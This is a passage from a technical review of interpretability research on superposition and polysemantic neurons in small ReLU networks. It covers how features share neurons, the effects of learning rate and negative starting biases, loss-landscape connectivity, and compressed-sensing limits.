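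Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 100 features and only 40 neurons, with importance 0.8^i. At two neurons per feature, 40 neurons can serve 20 features. The 20 most important features carry about 99% of the total importance, so a network that ignored the other 80 would lose little. When features were common, every neuron did in fact respond to a single feature:

| Feature frequency ε | Neurons |
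|---|---|
| 1 and 0.3 | all monosemantic |
| 0.1 | a few slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | a small number highly polysemantic, representing features of low importance |
| 0.01 and 0.003 | more of them polysemantic, and more strongly so |
| 0.001 | all highly polysemantic |

Elhage and colleagues judged how polysemantic the neurons were by looking at plots of their weights. The frequency at which sharing starts differs between networks. At ε = 0.3, two of the five neurons in the copying network were shared, but none of the 40 neurons in this one were. The experiment also can't show how much the network gains by sharing neurons, because the losses at different frequencies come from different tasks.

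At ε = 0.01 the same network contains both kinds of neurons. The monosemantic ones tend to represent the most important features. Many others have a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for several more. Nearly all the inputs that excite such a neuron most would contain its main feature, so a researcher who looked only at those inputs would think the neuron was monosemantic. The other features would appear only among its weaker activations. Elhage and colleagues point out that researchers had already found neurons like this in language models.

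### One neuron for two features

Elhage and colleagues traced the weights of a network with only a little sharing to see how a shared neuron can compute two absolute values. Most of its neurons computed absolute values in the expected way. The exceptions included two pairs of neurons. In each pair, one neuron served two features unequally and the other cancelled most of the resulting error.

Take a neuron with incoming weights of 2 from feature A and −½ from feature B, and outgoing weights of ½ to output A and 2 to output B. It fires when A is positive or B is negative:

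| Input | Neuron | Adds to output A | Adds to output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 0 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
| A = 0, B = −1 | ½ | ¼ (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

Each feature produces the right value in its own output, but A causes a large error in output B, while B causes only a small error in output A.

The second neuron removes the large error. Suppose it outputs 1 when A = 1 and has a weight of −5 to output B. The sum for output B is then 4 − 5 = −1, which the output's ReLU turns into the correct value, 0. The cancellation fails only if both features are active, which seldom happens when features are rare. With A = 1 and B = −1, for example, the first neuron outputs 2.5, so the sum for output B is 5 − 5 = 0 instead of 1.

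The unequal weights help because the second neuron corrects the error in only one output, B. With incoming weights of 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1, each feature would cause an error of 1 in the other's output. The second neuron could cancel the error in output B, but output A would still have a squared error of 1 whenever B = −1. With the unequal weights, that squared error is only 1/16. Two neurons could handle positive A and negative B separately, so this arrangement saves neurons only if the second neuron also has another use.

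On the version of the monosemanticity score that includes negative inputs, the first neuron scores 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8.

Elhage and colleagues believe the few weights this account doesn't explain act as small biases that apply only under certain conditions. Shi and colleagues note that the evidence for the mechanism comes only from the toy network they inspected.

### Dividing dimensions among features

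In both experiments, important features kept their own neurons longest. Scherlis and colleagues explain this kind of pattern with capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. Since the total capacity across features is at most k and no feature can have more than 1, minimising the loss can be seen as dividing a fixed amount of capacity among the features.

In the division of capacity that minimizes the loss, all the features that share dimensions have the same marginal benefit, meaning that a little more capacity for any of them would lower the loss equally. Otherwise, moving capacity from one to another would lower it further. The marginal benefit may be higher for a feature that already has a full dimension, because it can't receive any more, and lower for a feature with no capacity. Important features therefore get a whole dimension, less important ones share, and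 the least important get nothing. The argument assumes only that extra capacity never raises the loss and that some set of weights achieves each possible division, so it doesn't depend on the exact formula for capacity.

Whether features share a dimension depends on how the benefit grows with capacity. Suppose two equally important features compete for one dimension, and giving either one the full dimension would lower its loss by 1. If half a dimension lowers a feature's loss by 0.7, returns are diminishing, and splitting the dimension lowers the total loss by 1.4. If half a dimension lowers it by only 0.3, returns are increasing, and splitting lowers the total by 0.6, so it is better to give one feature the whole dimension and ignore the other.

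To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a network that squares its neurons' sums instead of applying ReLU. The correct output is a single number, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … + v_N x_N², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network adds up its k squared sums and a constant. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the lowest average loss for given weights is

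(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where wᵢ is the list of weights from feature i to the neurons. The first term measures how far each feature's contribution is from the correct size, and the second measures interference.

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average of x⁴ divided by the square of the average of x². It is 3 for a bell curve and large for a variable that is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. A feature that is active with frequency ε, and uniform between −a and a when active, has a kurtosis of 9/(5ε), so rarer features have higher kurtosis. As κ grows, errors in the first term add more to the loss relative to interference, and sharing becomes worthwhile.

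The switch comes at κ = 3. At or below this value, the k most important features get a dimension each and the network ignores the others. Above it, the best capacity for feature i is

Cᵢ = ((κ − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2)/(κ − 3),

with negative values replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1. The number λ is whatever makes the capacities add up to k. For uniform features, κ = 3 corresponds to ε = 0.6.

For example, suppose that four features with importances 12, 8, 7 and 2 compete for two dimensions. The formula gives these capacities:

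| ε | κ | Importance 12 | Importance 8 | Importance 7 | Importance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.36 | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.13 |

At ε = 0.36, λ is 10 and all three outcomes occur together. One network that achieves this division has neurons with the sums √12·x₁ and √6·x₂ + 2x₃. Squaring and adding them gives

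12x₁² + 6x₂² + 4x₃² + 9.8x₂x₃,

while the correct output is 12x₁² + 8x₂² + 7x₃² + 2x₄². The contributions of features 2 and 3 are too small, and there is a false term, 9.8x₂x₃, which is zero unless both are active. The average loss is 164. Giving features 1 and 2 a dimension each and ignoring the other two would produce a loss of 212.

As features become rarer in this model, their capacities get closer to being proportional to their importance. Even the most important feature ends up sharing a dimension, unless it is far more important than the rest. For example, with six features in three dimensions, five of them equally important, the sixth gets a full dimension at any frequency if it is at least 2.5 times as important as each of the others.

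Scherlis and colleagues also trained versions of their network with ReLU and GELU, and found the same general pattern of all-or-nothing representation for common features and gradual sharing for rare ones. The pattern was less regular in the simplest network of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses features linearly and applies ReLU only to the outputs. There, capacities often stuck near ½, probably because features formed pairs with opposite directions. With six features in three dimensions, some features shared dimensions even when they were orders of magnitude more important than the others. So whether the most important features each get a whole dimension depends on the network and the task.

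### From dimensions to neurons

Because rotation doesn't change capacity, a feature with a dimension to itself does not necessarily have a neuron to itself. If the two neurons' sums in the worked example are u and w, replacing them with (u + w)/√2 and (u − w)/√2 leaves the output unchanged, because the squares still add up to u² + w². Feature 1 still has a capacity of 1, but both neurons now respond to all three represented features.

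Capacity therefore predicts a single-feature neuron only if the feature's direction lies along a neuron's axis. The quadratic network does not favor this alignment, because it sums all its neurons with equal weight. In the ReLU networks of Elhage and colleagues, training did align important features with neurons. The capacity argument explains why those features did not share a dimension, and the ReLU seems to explain why they aligned with neurons.

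The number of features per neuron also depends on how features share dimensions, so it can differ greatly between two networks with the same capacities. If two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, a suitable rotation puts both on a single neuron without affecting the other neurons. In the quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions belong to one group. When that group spans several dimensions, its features spread over many neurons under any rotation.

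Finally, the argument describes the lowest possible loss, but training may stop at a worse solution. In a comment on the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for their simplest network, which has two features, one dimension and no biases. He reports that some settings have two separate minima, and that the better one can have a considerably smaller basin (the region of weight space from which training reaches it). He also found that when both features are common and important, there is a solution in which they have nearly the same weight, about 0.71, so the network confuses them.

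### Representing some features or all of them

In the quadratic model, N equally important features with a kurtosis above 3 each get the same capacity, k/N of a dimension. Networks with ReLU outputs can behave differently. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) showed this with larger versions of the network that compresses features linearly. These networks had 10,000 equally frequent and equally important features, with an average of 50 active at a time.

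In narrow networks, some features had directions of substantial length, while others had almost no length and were effectively ignored, even though nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As the width k increased, the number of represented features grew steadily until the network represented all of them. This number was always larger than k, so the represented features were in superposition even when the network ignored many others.

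Guo and colleagues explain the split by comparing two costs. Ignoring a feature costs about the same at any width, because the network makes an error whenever the feature is active. Representing it causes interference, which increases with the number of active features and decreases with width. If Nε features are active on average, the costs balance at a width of roughly

Nε · log(1/ε),

up to a constant factor. For 10,000 features with 50 active, this is about 265 dimensions before that factor. Below the critical width, the loss depends mainly on the ignored features and falls slowly as the network widens. Far above it, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/k, and doubling the number of active features nearly quadruples it.

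When features differ in frequency, the critical width rises because the network represents the rarest features last. The loss also falls, since frequent features take up more space and have less interference. The calculation treats interference as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. It matched the trends in the trained networks, but it is an approximation and covers only moderate differences in frequency.

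In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study when ReLU(WᵀWx + b) is positive for exactly the active features, where each feature is either 0 or 1. They prove that if the feature directions are spread out evenly enough and features are active at random, this happens with high probability for up to a constant times k/log N active features. Rearranged, this is nearly the same relation between width and active features that Guo and colleagues found. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but the evidence that training finds solutions with similar behaviour comes from the experiments.

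The limit is much lower if the network must handle every possible combination of active features. The number of active features can then grow only as √k, even for the most evenly spread directions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with 50 features in 25 dimensions, where every pair of directions has a dot product of 1/7 or −1/7. If s features are active, the reading for an inactive feature can be as high as s/7, and the reading for an active one as low as 1 − (s − 1)/7. A threshold can always separate the two only if s/7 is less than 1 − (s − 1)/7, so s can be at most 3. But they also show a case in which the network correctly identifies all six active features, because the worst combinations are rare.

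The constants in the theorem for random inputs are pessimistic. For 512 features in 64 dimensions, Jermyn and colleagues' default sizes, the theorem guarantees nothing, even with fewer than one feature active on average. It is more useful for showing how the limit changes with size than for predicting the limit in a particular toy network.

Both of these 2026 studies use a linear hidden layer, so their results concern directions rather than hidden neurons. But each output is a ReLU unit that has to pick out one feature from a compressed input, as the monosemantic neurons in Jermyn and colleagues' networks do.

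## Three networks with the same loss and different neurons

Polysemantic neurons form even in networks with more neurons than features, where features don't need to share. Jermyn and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 neurons for 512 features, enough for two neurons per feature. The number of monosemantic neurons depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, but the networks reached the same loss.

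### Recovering 512 features from 64 numbers

The task, called the feature decoder, is to recover the list f of 512 feature values after the random matrix P has compressed it into 64 numbers:

x = Pf, h = ReLU(W₁x + b), y = W₂h.

Here W₁ has 1,024 rows and 64 columns, b holds one bias per neuron, and W₂ has 512 rows and 1,024 columns. Training adjusts these roughly 590,000 numbers but leaves P fixed. The loss is the squared error, with every feature weighted equally. Unlike the networks of Elhage and colleagues, this one has biases on the neurons instead of the outputs, and its outputs have no ReLU. Because the neurons feed into W₂, the experimenter can change their number without changing the number of features or input dimensions.

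Many different lists of 512 values compress to the same 64 numbers, so the network can't recover every list exactly. It can do well only because few features are active at once. Each is active with frequency 1/64, which gives about 8 active features on average. In compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse lists from a small number of measurements, the number of dimensions needed is roughly Nε·log(1/ε), up to a constant factor. Guo and colleagues' critical width has the same expression. Its value here is 33, so 64 dimensions could plausibly be enough for good recovery.

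The network needs its ReLUs to take advantage of sparsity. Without them, each output would be a weighted sum of the 64 inputs plus a constant, and the best such network could recover only 64/512, or an eighth, of the features' variance. Its average loss would be about 2.3, not much better than the 2.7 of a network that always outputs zero.

The networks started with random weights about 1/√64 = 0.125 in size and small random biases averaging zero. Jermyn and colleagues trained them with LAMB, an optimisation method suited to large batches. Each batch contained 8,192 examples, and each feature was active in about 128 of them. The learning rate followed a cosine curve, which worked slightly faster than a constant rate. The networks in the comparison differed in their peak learning rate.

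Each batch was newly generated, so a network could not lower its loss by memorising examples. The loss had no penalty for large weights or many active neurons, so it did not directly reward monosemantic neurons. Training continued well after the loss stopped falling.

### Three maps

The networks all reached the same loss, but higher learning rates produced more monosemantic neurons and a more negative average bias. The loss was slightly lower at higher rates according to a caption in the paper, but indistinguishable according to the text, so any difference must be small.

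Jermyn and colleagues drew sorted activation maps for three of the networks. At the lowest of the three learning rates, a large fraction of the neurons respond to most of the 512 features. A neuron that responded equally to 400 features would have a monosemanticity score of 0.0025. At the middle rate, the neurons in the upper rows of the map each respond to one feature and form a clean diagonal line, with polysemantic neurons below them. At the highest rate, even more neurons respond to a single feature.

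In the network with the highest learning rate in the comparison, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and 5 had two. The other 4 had "mostly-monosemantic" neurons, with scores between 0.9 and 0.999. The network therefore had 513 monosemantic neurons, one more than the number of features but only about half of its 1,024 neurons. A second neuron for the same feature helps the network determine whether the feature is really present, so it isn't redundant.

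This one network shows that nearly every feature could have had its own neuron without raising the loss. The networks trained at low learning rates had the same number of neurons and the same kind of data, so a shortage of neurons cannot explain why so many of their neurons were polysemantic. Shi and colleagues list initialisation and regularisation (penalties added to the loss) as causes of polysemantic neurons in networks with enough room for every feature. In the networks here, changing the learning rate alone was enough to produce them.

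The losses do not always match, however. Jermyn and colleagues also trained networks with 2,048 neurons on their absolute-value task. Higher learning rates again produced more monosemantic neurons, but the more monosemantic networks had lower losses. The spare neurons may also be unrealistic. When a reader pointed out that a language model probably has more features than neurons, Jermyn and colleagues agreed, but they thought it might be possible to build models with more neurons than important features.

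### The networks nobody could explain

Jermyn and colleagues could not work out how their most polysemantic networks solve the feature decoder task, even though the features are known, the networks have a single layer of neurons, and the correct answer is simple.

They could rule out that the polysemantic neurons were cancelling interference between particular pairs of features, as some did in the networks of Elhage and colleagues. A neuron that responds to most of the 512 features is unlikely to do this, since its output changes with nearly everything in the input.

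They then tried several other ways of finding a pattern:

- reordering the rows and columns of the activation table to put similar ones next to each other
- using cosine similarity to compare response patterns
- clamping neurons, which means holding their outputs at fixed values
- checking how the responses changed when several features were active together

None of these revealed the algorithm. The researchers did explain the polysemantic neurons that remain in the most monosemantic networks, a much smaller group. They expected a similar analysis to help with the absolute-value task but were less hopeful about the highly polysemantic decoders.

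So the networks have the same loss, but some are easier to understand than others. A researcher can label about half the neurons in one of them by feature, but in another, even knowing every true feature and every weight was not enough to understand it.

### Biases sorted by score

The maps show what activates each neuron but not why some neurons are much more selective than others. Jermyn and colleagues therefore plotted the neurons' biases in the same order, from highest to lowest monosemanticity score. In each network, the monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases and the most polysemantic ones had moderately positive biases.

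Geometry explains part of this pattern. With 512 features packed into 64 dimensions, a neuron almost certainly needs a negative bias to respond to only one of them.

The positive biases are more informative, because a neuron with a slightly negative bias could also respond to many features. But the score exaggerates the contrast, since a positive bias lowers a neuron's score even if the neuron has almost no weight on most features.

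Some neurons fall between the two groups, with biases close to zero. Their weights are also small, so they contribute little to the output, and Jermyn and colleagues did not know what purpose they serve. The score does not weight neurons by their contribution, so the share of neurons below the 0.999 cutoff overstates how much of the network's computation is polysemantic.

### Features with unequal frequencies

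Jermyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with the i^(−1.1) frequencies that imitate language, which make the most common feature active about 950 times as often as the rarest. Again, the final losses were the same at different learning rates, and the highest rates gave the most monosemantic neurons and the most negative average biases.

But the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising long after the loss had flattened. Jermyn and colleagues attribute this to rare features, which take a long time to learn and barely affect the loss. The feature frequencies make this plausible. The rarest 256 features account for only about 7% of all feature activations, and so for about 7% of the loss of a network that always outputs zero. The rarest 100 account for about 2%, so a network could gain a hundred monosemantic neurons for rare features while its loss curve looked almost flat.

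Anyone repeating the experiment should therefore keep training after the loss levels off. A count of monosemantic neurons taken when it first levels off could be too low, and a difference in counts between two networks might only mean that one learns rare features faster.

### Why the learning rate might matter

Jermyn and colleagues report the effect of the learning rate without explaining it. Two other studies suggest how large steps could lead to more selective neurons, though neither was about the feature decoder.

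In *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (2022), Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues trained networks to classify noisy inputs. Each input has one active coordinate, either positive or negative, and the network must report its sign. In their simplest network, one set of neurons detects positive values and another detects negative values, all with the same bias b. The only three trained numbers are b and the two sets' outgoing weights, a⁺ and a⁻. A good solution has a negative bias, which stops the neurons from responding to noise.

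With 200 coordinates, learning rates of 0.000025 and 0.00025 left the bias almost unchanged, while 0.0025 made it clearly negative. Runs with lower learning rates had proportionally more iterations, so the learning rate multiplied by the number of iterations was the same in each run and can't explain the difference.

Early in training, the loss behaves approximately like

ℓ(A · g(b)), with A = d(a⁺ + a⁻),

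where g(b) is the average output of a neuron that receives only noise, and ℓ is a symmetric function with its minimum at 0. This loss is lowest when A = 0, whatever the bias is. If the steps are small, A shrinks smoothly to 0 and the bias stops moving. If they are large, A overshoots 0 and swings from one side to the other. Whichever side A is on, the gradient pushes the bias down. As the bias falls, g(b) shrinks and the loss becomes less steep in A, until the steps are no longer too large and the swings die out.

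For this approximate model, Ahn and colleagues prove that the final bias is close to zero at learning rates below 8π/d² (about 0.0006 for 200 coordinates) and clearly negative above that. They also saw biases fall steadily in a larger network that had to learn the feature directions.

This matches the more negative biases that Jermyn and colleagues found at higher learning rates. However, the feature decoder has a different loss, a different optimisation method and new examples in every batch, so the same threshold doesn't apply to it. The mechanism would apply only if the decoder's weights also swing back and forth early in training.

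*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) describes a more general effect. With large steps, the weights can jump between the two sides of a valley in the loss, and the loss stops falling for a while. They found that this jumping acts like noise that favours sparse representations, which became sparser the longer the jumping lasted. A monosemantic neuron for a rare feature is silent most of the time, so a preference for sparse activity could well produce more of them. But a neuron can also be silent most of the time because it responds only to rare combinations of features, so sparse activity does not imply monosemanticity.

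### Are the solutions in separate basins?

Jermyn and colleagues weakly believe that the monosemantic and polysemantic networks lie in different basins, meaning that no path through weight space connects them without raising the loss. They argue that if such a path existed, training would keep moving the weights along it after the loss had levelled off, in whatever direction the training method favours. The number of monosemantic neurons would then drift, but they saw little sign of this.

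The power-law networks look like a counterexample, because their number of monosemantic neurons kept increasing. In a public discussion of the results, the authors replied that these networks were still refining one solution by adding rare features, and that the number settled in most other long runs. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the argument harder to test, because drifting along a path and slowly learning rare features would both change the number of monosemantic neurons while the loss stayed nearly flat.

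The lack of drift is also weak evidence that no equal-loss path exists, because the weights might stay put even if there were one. The gradient has no component along such a path, so only training noise and the finite step size can move the weights along it. Batches of 8,192 examples keep the noise small, and a cosine schedule spends part of its time at learning rates close to zero.

As a direct test, a reader suggested reordering the neurons of one trained network to match another's as closely as possible, then measuring the loss at points on the straight line between their weights. Reordering is necessary because two networks with identical neurons in a different order compute the same function but have very different weights. The authors had not tried this and were wary of it, because other researchers had disagreed about whether the method's results could be replicated, and the results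 seemed to depend on the optimisation method and the learning rate. They proposed adding a penalty that pulls one network's weights towards the other's, and measuring how strong the penalty must be before that network switches solutions. The reader replied that this assumes the two solutions lie in separate basins.

Even if the loss rose along the straight line, a curved path could still avoid the barrier. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained some image classifiers on pictures with a small added box whose position revealed the correct answer, and others on pictures without the box. The first group relied on the box and the second ignored it. Straight lines between the two kinds of network crossed a barrier, even after reordering, but simple curved paths did not, so networks can use very different methods and still be connected. Lubana and colleagues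 state that a path without a barrier always exists if the networks have enough spare parameters, but this condition may not hold for a feature decoder trained on an endless supply of new examples.

Other theoretical results leave the question open:

- *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) proves that all the best possible solutions of certain two-layer ReLU networks are connected once the layer is wide enough. The proof assumes a penalty on large weights, which the feature decoders lacked, and nobody knows whether their solutions are the best possible.
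- *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) limits how high the barrier between two solutions can be, and the limit falls as the layer gets wider. The result doesn't depend on how the networks were trained, but it covers only a restricted type of network.
- *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) shows that some two-layer networks have disconnected minima even with more parameters than they need.

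The experiments therefore give strong evidence that training can reach very different solutions with the same loss, but only weak evidence that barriers separate them. Searching for curved low-loss paths between the trained networks would be a better test than the lack of drift. Finding one would refute the claim, though failing to find one would not prove it. If there are barriers, there could be a basin for each level of monosemanticity, or several at the same level, as the reader pointed out, rather than just one monosemantic basin and one polysemantic one.

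## Starting training with negative biases

In the feature decoders, the monosemantic neurons ended up with negative biases and the most polysemantic ones with positive biases. Jermyn and colleagues then started training with negative biases to test whether this would lead a network to the monosemantic solution. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic, even at learning rates that normally leave most neurons polysemantic.

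### The procedure

The method changes the starting biases and adds a temporary pull on them. Everything else about the feature decoder (512 features, 64 inputs and usually 1,024 neurons) stays the same:

1. Draw small random biases as usual, then subtract 1 from each.
2. During the first half of training, shrink every bias towards zero by a small fraction at each step. This is weight decay, applied here only to the biases.
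3. Switch the decay off for the second half.

After the first step, no neuron fires, because the weighted sums in an untrained network are much smaller than 1. The network outputs zero for every example and can't learn. The gradient for an outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's output, which is zero. The gradient for an incoming weight or a bias is proportional to the slope of the ReLU, which is also zero when its input is negative.

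The decay doesn't depend on the loss, so it shrinks the biases even when the gradients are zero. Once the biases have shrunk enough, neurons begin to fire on the examples that give them the largest sums. Those neurons then have nonzero gradients and train normally.

Switching off the decay means the final network minimises the same loss as a normally trained one, so the two are comparable. Neurons must become active before the decay stops, because after that an inactive neuron has no gradient and nothing else to reactivate it.

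When training started with negative biases, networks trained at different learning rates all had similar, high numbers of monosemantic neurons, and only a small band of polysemantic neurons remained. Their loss was similar to or slightly lower than that of normally trained networks. The method also worked when feature frequencies followed the power law that imitates language. There, the number of monosemantic neurons again kept rising after the loss had flattened.

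### How negative the biases must be

The starting bias has to be large compared with a neuron's typical weighted sum. At the start of training, each neuron has random incoming weights of about 1/√d, so its weight vector has a length of about 1. Each feature has an average squared value of ε/3, so the typical size of the weighted sum is proportional to √ε. At the default frequency of 1/64, √ε is 0.125. If the feature directions have length 1, the constant factor is about 1.6, which makes the typical sum about 0.2, well below the magnitude of a −1 bias.

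Jermyn and colleagues varied the starting bias at five feature frequencies ε between 1/16 and 1/256, for which −√ε ranges from −0.25 to about −0.06. At each frequency, the number of monosemantic neurons fell steeply once the starting bias was less negative than roughly −√ε. With more negative biases, 30–50% of the neurons were monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 per feature, since the networks had twice as many neurons as features.

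Once the starting bias was more negative than −√ε, its exact value made little difference, as we would expect from a bias that shrinks by a fixed fraction at each step. Such a bias halves three times between −1 and −0.125, and starting at −2 would add only one more halving.

The experiment also separates the effects of negative initial biases and bias decay. At a given frequency, every network had the same bias decay, but those whose biases started near zero had few monosemantic neurons, so decay alone doesn't produce many of them. Comparisons between frequencies are harder to interpret because the runs at 1/16 used ten times the decay rate of the others.

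The threshold may exist because a neuron with a weak negative bias fires on ordinary examples from the first step, so its weights are pulled towards many features at once. With a strong negative bias, the neuron fires at first only on examples with unusually large sums. Those examples are more likely to contain the features that its random weights already favour, which gives those features an early advantage. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it directly.

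### Comparison with an L1 penalty

The standard way to make neurons fire less often is an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the neurons' total activity to the loss. At Chris Olah's suggestion, Jermyn and colleagues trained decoders with penalties of various strengths and compared them with an unpenalised network that started with negative biases. The unpenalised network was about as monosemantic as the best penalised one, and its loss was comparable or lower. According to the text, the penalised networks started with an average bias of zero, but the paper's list of settings gives −1 for this group of runs, so anyone repeating the comparison should check the code.

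Each method has a setting that needs tuning. If the L1 penalty is too strong, the network performs worse on its task, and if it is too weak, more neurons are polysemantic. If the biases decay too fast, more neurons are polysemantic, and if they decay too slowly, training takes a long time.

The starting biases affect which solution training reaches, but unlike the penalty, they don't change which solutions have the lowest total loss. A researcher can use both.

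When an L1 penalty is used on its own, a ReLU network can also lower it without making any neuron fire less often. Halving the incoming weights and biases and doubling the outgoing weights halves the penalty but leaves the network's outputs unchanged, and the network can do this repeatedly. Unless something limits the outgoing weights, the effect of a given penalty may therefore depend on how long training lasts.

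### Changing the number of neurons

To study the effect of width, Jermyn and colleagues trained pairs of decoders with between 16 and 1,024 neurons. One network in each pair started with biases near zero and the other with biases near −1. The second kind had many more monosemantic neurons, but the effect on the loss depended on the width:

| Number of neurons | Loss with negative starting biases |
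|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | indistinguishable |
| 256, 384 and 512 | slightly higher |
| more than 512 | lower |

The change occurs when the number of neurons passes the number of features. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that one or more neurons per feature is the natural solution to this task when there are enough neurons, and that polysemanticity compensates for a shortage. The losses are consistent with this, but polysemantic neurons also formed in wide networks with enough neurons. The number of neurons seems to determine whether it is useful for features to share neurons, but the starting biases influence whether they do.

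They also conclude that networks with fewer neurons than features can become more monosemantic without increasing the loss. Their comparison supports this for up to 128 neurons, but between 256 and 512 neurons the more monosemantic networks had slightly higher loss. In a public discussion of the results, they added that these narrower networks tend to represent some features with their own neurons and others with shared neurons, rather than ignoring every feature that can't have its own neuron.

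The loss fell as the layer widened, but improved very little once there were about as many neurons as features. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising with width, but their share of all neurons peaked when the layer had one neuron per feature. That peak may partly reflect limited training time, since the widest networks were still gaining monosemantic neurons when training ended.

Jermyn and colleagues also varied the batch size with width to keep the hardware busy. They used 2²³/k examples per batch for a network with k neurons, which is 8,192 for 1,024 neurons and 524,288 for 16. Wider networks therefore had noisier gradients, which complicates comparisons between widths but not between the two networks in a pair.

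#### Sparse weight matrices

Wider layers need more compute because the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Leaving out most of the connections could reduce the compute needed. Jermyn and colleagues tried this with a random pattern of connections that stayed fixed throughout training. Removing even a modest share of the weights raised the loss so much that a dense network using the same amount of compute did better.

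One possible reason is that features interfere with each other more when a neuron is connected to only half of the inputs. Each feature's random direction is spread over all 64 inputs, so such a neuron receives the features as if they had been squeezed into 32 dimensions.

A pattern that adapts during training may work better. In the same public discussion, the researchers reported preliminary results in which repeatedly removing the smallest weights and adding new connections elsewhere did much better than using a fixed pattern.

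### Changing how often features occur

The method works best at intermediate feature frequencies. With biases starting at −1, the number of monosemantic neurons peaked at a feature frequency of about 1/32, or 16 active features per example. At about 1/4, or 128 active features, there were almost none.

The decline at low frequencies comes from the training schedule. In a batch of 8,192 examples, a feature with frequency 1/32 is active about 256 times, but one with frequency 1/256 is active only about 32 times. The network learns rare features more slowly, so the negative biases have mostly decayed before it learns them. Slower decay produced more monosemantic neurons at these frequencies. Jermyn and colleagues expect that even slower decay and longer runs would make the share of monosemantic neurons high at all frequencies.

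The decline at high frequencies has a different cause, which they explain with the compressed-sensing estimate that exact recovery takes on the order of Nε·log(1/ε) dimensions. They treat the logarithm as close to 1, so the type of recovery possible should change near Nε = d. The network can recover the list almost exactly when there are far fewer active features than dimensions, but can only approximate it when there are more, so it makes sense that training finds a different algorithm.

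This argument locates the threshold only roughly, because the constant is unspecified and the logarithm is 2.1 at ε = 1/8 and 3.5 at ε = 1/32. *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (Wu and Verdú, 2011) gives sharper thresholds for lists in which each entry is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise comes from a continuous distribution, as the features here do. For very long lists compressed by a random matrix, Wu and Verdú prove that the best possible decoder needs just over Nε dimensions, with no logarithm.

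Practical decoders need more. One standard method uses linear programming to find the non-negative list with the smallest total that matches the compressed numbers. Applying the formula that Wu and Verdú give for its threshold to 512 features produces these values:

| ε | Active features (Nε), also the minimum dimensions for any decoder | Dimensions needed by linear programming |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 8 | 37 |
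| 1/32 | 16 | 62 |
| 1/16 | 32 | 100 |
| 1/8 | 64 | 157 |
| 1/4 | 128 | 240 |

Because the networks have 64 dimensions, linear programming begins to fail just above ε = 1/32, where the number of monosemantic neurons starts to decrease. Even the best possible decoder fails above ε = 1/8, the boundary that Jermyn and colleagues identify.

The match is encouraging but could be partly a coincidence. The thresholds apply to exact recovery of very long lists, while the network has one layer of neurons and only needs to keep its average squared error low.

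The networks changed gradually with frequency, unlike compressed sensing, where the switch from success to failure becomes abrupt as the lists grow longer. Sorted activation maps from either side of Nε = d show the highly polysemantic neurons becoming more numerous and more active, while the monosemantic ones become fewer and weaker.

Three things could make the change more gradual. With only 512 features, the threshold is blurred. The number of active features also varies between examples, typically by about 7 or 8 either way when the average is 64, so the same network has to handle both easier and harder cases. Finally, because the network minimises an average error, it can combine two partial solutions instead of choosing one.

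### Other activation functions

Negative starting biases also produce monosemantic neurons with GELU, but the starting value has to be much more precise than with ReLU, where any bias well below −√ε worked. With GELU, the number of monosemantic neurons peaked sharply at a starting bias of about −1. The peak shifted slightly with the learning rate.

Jermyn and colleagues don't know why this value works best, but they aren't surprised that GELU has a preferred value. Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, so the only scales that matter come from the weights and the data. GELU has a scale of its own, since its output has a minimum of −0.17 at an input of about −0.75. Jermyn and colleagues recommend starting the biases near −1 and making the initial weights small enough that the weighted sums are small compared with 1. Otherwise, the sums would outweigh the biases.

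The location of GELU's minimum offers a partial explanation. The slope is zero there, so a neuron near that point barely responds to small changes in its input, much like a silent ReLU neuron. Decay would carry a bias of −1 towards this point early in training. But it would eventually carry more negative biases through the same region, so this doesn't explain why they work less well.

The researchers also tried SoLU, an activation function in which the most active neurons in a layer suppress the rest. These networks behaved so differently from the ReLU networks that the researchers stopped without clear results.

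In other tasks, the activation function matters even without special starting biases. Abedsoltan and colleagues found that in their networks trained on clustered data, about 16% of the 3,879 important ReLU neurons had weights that matched a single cluster, compared with 78% of the 431 important GELU neurons. About 400 of the matching ReLU neurons and 150 of the matching GELU neurons also got more than half of their mean squared output from that cluster. ReLU produced more neurons that met both criteria, but they made up a smaller share of the important neurons (about 10%, compared with 36% for GELU).

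### Two other tasks

The feature decoder has one output for each feature, which might lead the network to give each feature a neuron. A second task, the random re-projector, removes this one-to-one match. The network receives the same compressed features, Pf, but has to output Qf, where Q is a different fixed random matrix. Each of the 64 outputs mixes all 512 features.

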